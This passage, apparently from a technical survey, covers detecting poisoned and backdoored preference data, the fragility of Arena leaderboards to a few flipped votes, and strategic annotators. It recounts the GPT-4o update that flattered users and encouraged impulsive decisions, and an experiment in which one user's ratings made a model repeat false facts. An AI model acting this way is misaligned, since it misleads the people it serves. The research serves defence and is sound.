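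Some of the attacks on DPO in the previous section added triggers as well as flipping labels, so they may leave a similar pattern. The pattern would probably be weaker, because both answers follow the same prompt and subtracting one gradient from the other can cancel part of the trigger's contribution. Other attacks spread over several directions. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) notes that this can happen with poisoned code and describes an extension that uses several singular vectors.

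In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) detect inserted backdoors without comparing examples with each other. The gradient for one layer is a matrix, and they found that its singular values are more even for poisoned examples than for clean ones. On four question-answering datasets with 10% poisoned examples, filtering reduced the attacks' success rate on Llama 2 7B from 50–99% to zero. On one dataset, WebQA, GradSentry caught every poisoned example, but nearly half of the examples it flagged were clean.

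This method couldn't detect a flipped DPO label at the reference model, because the flip multiplies the gradient matrix by −1, which leaves its singular values unchanged.

### The cost of a gradient for every pair

Ordinary training adds up the gradients in a batch and then discards them, whereas SEVER must compare the gradients of individual pairs. For a model with 8 billion parameters, one full gradient takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so storing the gradients for 100,000 pairs would take 1.6 petabytes. SEVER also refits the model after each round of removals, which for a language model means repeating the fine-tuning.

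Most applications make the gradients smaller by training only a small set of added weights. In the experiments by Min and colleagues, each gradient still had 42 million entries and took up 160 megabytes, so 100,000 pairs needed up to 16 terabytes. They compressed each gradient to 65,000 numbers by shuffling its entries, applying a random projection and adding up the results in equal-sized groups. This reduced the total to about 26 gigabytes. Compression took 11.1 hours for 100,000 pairs, and calculating all the influence scores then took 92 seconds.

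Such compression suits SEVER's scores because they depend only on the dot products between gradients, which a random projection preserves on average. A more efficient version never forms the full gradient. As *Follow the Gradient* (2026) explains, each token contributes the product of two vectors to a layer's gradient, one from the layer's input and one from the error at its output, and the gradient is the sum of these products. Projecting both vectors before multiplying them gives a much smaller matrix. *LoRIF* (2026) compresses this matrix further by storing a low-rank approximation. For a 64 × 64 matrix, a rank-1 approximation needs 128 numbers instead of 4,096.

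*dattri-LLM* (2026), a software library, offers several kinds of random projection. It has to use the same projection for all the gradients a developer wants to compare, even those from different training steps. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) points out that, even with projection, each example still needs its own backward pass through the model to compute its gradient.

Using only part of the gradient takes less computation. GradSentry uses the gradient of the model's output layer, keeps an eighth of its rows and columns, and computes 16 singular values. This takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example on a 7-billion-parameter model, or 33 to 83 minutes for 100,000 examples. DTV filters each batch during training, which avoids storing gradients for the whole dataset but still requires a separate gradient for each example in the batch. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, DTV lengthened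 training from 120–144 hours to 168–192 hours.

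## Pooled votes and the people behind them

A developer can pool the judgements of many people by taking a majority vote on each pair or by fitting one set of scores to everybody's votes. Pooling cancels mistakes that people make independently, but not a bias they share, and it can give one person who casts many votes more influence than everyone else together.

### A first place that depends on two votes

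Public leaderboards for language models pool the preferences of many people. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt, compare the answers of two unnamed models, and vote for one or declare a tie. The site fits the Bradley-Terry model to the votes, which gives each language model a score. This is a logistic fit like those in the earlier sections, with difference vectors that contain 1 for the winning model, −1 for the losing one and 0 for the rest. Arena publishes the scores on a larger scale, where a 100-point lead means winning 64% of the votes between two models, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), which uses the same fit.

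Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, asked how few votes could be removed to change the top-ranked model. There are too many subsets to test them all, so they estimated how much each vote shifts the gap between two models, removed the votes with the largest estimated effect, and refitted the scores. The refit confirmed every change they report, though they may have missed smaller sets. On 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two votes swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4, and removing three changed the top five.

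In both removed votes, one of the two leaders lost to a far weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Such upsets have the most influence for the same reason that flipped pairs gain weight in DPO. If the fit gave a model a 90% chance of winning, its loss has a weight of 0.9.

The leaders' scores must have been very close for two votes to swap them. To estimate roughly how close, suppose a model has 5,000 votes and σ(z)σ(−z) averages 0.2 over them. Removing one upset loss raises its score by about 0.9/(0.2 × 5,000) = 0.0009, or 0.16 points on the published scale. The score's standard error is about 5.5 points, so two votes can swap only models whose gap is a small fraction of that error.

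More votes don't solve this if the two models are equally good. With n votes each, the chance gap between their scores shrinks as 1/√n, while the effect of a single vote shrinks as 1/n. The number of votes needed to swap their ranks therefore grows only as √n and falls as a share of all votes.

Near ties remain common. In early September 2026, the top two models on Arena had 1507 ± 5 points from 27,189 votes and 1505 ± 4 points from 72,099 (IT之家, *AI大模型周榜*, 2026). A 2-point lead means winning 50.3% of the time. Distinguishing that from 50% would take about 116,000 direct votes between the two models, while a 100-point lead would need only about 50.

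The table shows how many votes must be removed or flipped to change the leader in several datasets. The "leading group" is the set of models that no other model clearly beats, judging by their confidence intervals. The flip counts come from a follow-up by Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*.

| Dataset | Votes | Removals: leader | Removals: leading group | Flips: leader |
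|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 57,477 | 2 | 29 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 75 | 6 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 125 | 25 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 25 | – |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 160 | 12 |
| MT-Bench, experts | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |

On the human votes from Chatbot Arena, Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed five removals where Huang and colleagues needed two, possibly because they treat ties differently. Flips are more efficient than removals, as the earlier identity for flipped pairs implies. A flip always shifts the gradient by one unit, while removing a vote between equal models shifts it by half a unit. On MT-Bench, 46 flips had the same effect as 92 removals.

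Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because experts judged answers to carefully designed questions. The experts can't be the whole explanation, because with an AI judge it still took 40 of 2,400 votes to change the leader. MT-Bench also compares only six models, whose scores may be further apart.

Random removals do much less harm. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the human votes from Chatbot Arena, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. In every other dataset, the leader stayed first in all trials. The order as a whole is also fairly stable. Oyarhoseini and colleagues report that flipping 30 chosen votes lowered Kendall's τ, which measures agreement with the original order, from 1 to about 0.985. With 64 models, that means about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models swapped order.

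### How Arena has changed

Arena had always published confidence intervals, as Arena (2025) points out, but readers could still take first place at face value. Since November 2025, Arena has printed a range of possible ranks beside each rank. A model's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is 1 plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. In the September example, the two models count as tied because their intervals, 1502 to 1512 and 1501 to 1509, overlap.

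Confidence intervals describe random variation and are little help in judging the effect of changing deliberately chosen votes. Oyarhoseini and colleagues repeated their test with a stricter criterion, under which one model had to overtake another by more than their confidence intervals. Meeting this criterion took about 13 times as many changes on average. At the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena, it took 12 flipped votes instead of one.

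Someone who wants to cast such votes must first know which model wrote which answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, a 2025 study carried out with Arena's developers, found that an attacker could identify the model more than 95% of the time. The researchers judged that measures such as bot protection, rate limits and detecting malicious users make an attack much more expensive. Since September 2025, Arena has also removed votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

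Developers can exploit chance without casting a vote. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies producers who enter many near-identical variants of a model and benefit from the luckiest score. If ten equally good variants each have a margin of error of ±5 points, the best of them will score about 4 points too high on average, twice the gap between the leaders in September. Under Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, developers can test several variants anonymously before release. Arena marks the released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in, which should remove most of this advantage.

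Voters also share a preference for longer and more heavily formatted answers, so Arena adds length and formatting to the fit and estimates how much they contribute to a win. *RSI Arena* notes that this correction has been the default since May 2025. In May 2026, Arena added two more corrections for votes collected during ordinary chats. One is for a preference for the answer on the left, and the other is for the advantage a model has when a model from the same company wrote the earlier replies. Arena can correct for a bias only after somebody has suspected it and measured the feature behind it.

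### Three annotators and a majority vote

Majority voting pools labels for a single pair. Suppose three annotators each make a mistake 20% of the time, independently of one another. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them err or all three do:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 10.4%.

With five annotators the error falls to 5.8%, and with seven to 3.3%.

Whether repeated labelling is worthwhile depends on what the labels are for. With 300 labels, a developer could label 300 pairs once or 100 pairs three times. By the earlier sample-size rule, the first option estimates the direction of the mean difference about as precisely as 108 clean pairs would, and the second about as precisely as 63. Labelling new pairs therefore improves an average more than relabelling old ones. Repeated labels are more useful when individual labels matter, such as when building a test set, finding flipped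 pairs, or training a flexible model that might memorise mistakes.

The 10.4% figure also holds only if annotators' mistakes on each pair are independent. Suppose annotators like long answers, and the better answer is much shorter in a quarter of the pairs. Each annotator errs on 65% of those pairs and 5% of the others, so the overall error is still 20%. A majority of three is wrong on 72% of the difficult quarter, and its error across all pairs is 18.5%, hardly better than one annotator's. Five annotators do worse than three, with an error of 19.2%. As more join, the error approaches 25%, because the majority chooses the long answer in nearly all the difficult pairs. Crowdworkers in MultiPref also sometimes agreed on a label that unanimous experts rejected.

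Deliberately wrong votes do even more damage. If one of the three annotators always votes for the worse answer, the majority is right only when both of the others are, so its error is 1 − 0.8² = 36%, compared with 20% for a single honest annotator. If two of the three coordinate their votes, they decide every pair.

### Counting labels or counting people

Giving each model a single score also hides differences between voters. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) finds that Arena votes violate the assumption of one score per model, and names differences in voters' tastes as one possible reason. If voters differ, the number of labels each one supplies matters.

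*WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for video generators, uses 2,696 votes from seven annotators, three of whom supplied 61% of them. It counts each vote equally and computes confidence intervals by resampling votes. The intervals therefore indicate how much the ranking might change with other votes from the same seven people, but not how much it might change with seven different people.

Suppose five annotators label 100 pairs, and we measure how much longer the preferred answers are than the rejected ones, in tens of words. Four annotators label 10 pairs each and average −2, −1, −1 and 0, so most of them tend to prefer shorter answers. The fifth labels 60 pairs and averages 4. The table also shows what happens if the fifth always chooses the longer answer, which raises that person's average to 10.

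| Way of pooling | Fifth person is honest | Fifth person always picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average over labels | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| Average over people | 0 | 1.2 |
| Median over people | −1 | −1 |

A developer could conclude from the same honest labels that people want longer answers, don't care about length, or want shorter ones, depending on how the labels are combined. Averaging over labels gives the fifth person 60% of the influence. Averaging over people reduces this to 20%, but the fifth person can still shift the result by exaggerating. Exaggerating doesn't move the median, because that person's value was already above it.

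This protection can reduce precision. If all five people had the same taste and differed only by random error, the average over people would be only as precise as an average of 60 labels, because it gives the four small samples as much weight as the large one. The median also ignores how strongly people feel. If three people have a value of 1 and two have a value of −9, the median is 1, but the average is −3.

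Counting people also requires knowing which accounts belong to the same person. If the fifth person opens four more accounts and votes the same way from all of them, the median rises from −1 to 4. Limiting how many accounts each person can open therefore matters as much as the choice of average.

*Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (2026) models each judge separately instead of counting labels or using equal weights. It tests the resulting rankings by adding noisy judges to existing data.

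### Medians and people who exaggerate

Unlike an adversary, who wants to do damage, an annotator who exaggerates only wants the model to suit their own taste. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for k annotators who each label n pairs. Each annotator has personal weights on d known features, and the developer wants to maximise average satisfaction. A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by labelling as though they had different weights.

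Methods that add up everyone's weights are not strategyproof, meaning an annotator can gain by labeling dishonestly. In an example based on a proof by Kleine Buening and colleagues, the first annotator has weights (1, 0) and the second has (0, 1). Answer A has the features (1/2, 1/2) and answer B has (3/4, 0). With honest labels, the summed weights are (1, 1), so A wins by 1 to 3/4. If the first annotator labels as though their weights were (1, −1), the sum becomes (1, 0) and B wins by 3/4 to 1/2. The first annotator's satisfaction rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the second's falls from 1/2 to zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a single strategic annotator can make the result almost arbitrarily bad.

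According to a classic theorem on voting, a strategyproof rule, under which nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best policy, where k is the number of annotators. With five annotators, it could achieve as little as 20% of the possible satisfaction.

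They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof:

1. Fit a separate Bradley-Terry model to each annotator's labels, which gives an estimate of that person's weights and a region of uncertainty around it.
2. Take the median across people for each feature, for every combination of weights that the regions allow.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

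The most that anyone can gain by misreporting shrinks as √(d/n). The loss in average satisfaction is at most of order

√(d/k) + k√(d/n).

The first term falls as more people take part, provided the median of their weights approaches the mean, which wouldn't happen if opinions were lopsided. The second term comes from errors in estimating each person's weights. Ignoring constants and differences in how well the data covers the possible answers, it becomes as small as the first only when each of the k people labels k³ pairs, which is a million pairs each for 100 people. This is an upper bound, so far fewer may be enough in practice, but a typical annotator's few hundred labels would be too few to estimate many weights well.

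The proof also assumes that a policy can set every feature independently within some range, but in real answers, thoroughness usually adds length. Taking the median separately for each feature can discard what people care about. If three people have the weights (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), every median is zero, so the method gives all answers the same score.

Medians don't always encourage honesty, either. In *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024), annotators report how strongly they prefer one answer, the system adopts the median report for each prompt, and all annotators want their own report to be adopted. Those with unusual opinions do better by shifting their reports towards the median they expect. All the reports converge on a common value, which may not be anyone's real opinion.

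### When users' ratings mislead a model

In the best-documented case, which involved no cheating, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The company didn't isolate the effect of the ratings, and says the model's memory of earlier conversations may also have contributed.

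Pooling by person would probably not have helped. If most users rate agreeable answers a little higher, the average over ratings, the average over people and the median over people are all higher for those answers.

The tests before release had the same weakness. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. It began to withdraw the update three days after release. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

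In the same month, Arena said Meta had not made it clear enough that the version of Llama 4 Maverick it entered on the leaderboard was customised to appeal to human voters, according to a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). Arena added the publicly available version, released more than 2,000 of the comparisons for inspection, and changed its rules. The voters may all have been sincere, but they had rated a different model from the one people could download.

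Deliberate manipulation through ratings has so far been shown mainly in experiments. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that a single user without special access could change a feedback-trained model for everyone, using only prompts and ratings. The resulting models repeated invented facts and false financial news, or wrote less secure code.

One user can have so much influence because few others are likely to rate answers on the same obscure subject. Neither an average over millions of ratings nor a median offers protection if one person supplies all the ratings on a topic. A developer could require ratings from several unrelated users before a topic affects training, although this again depends on knowing whether different accounts belong to different people.
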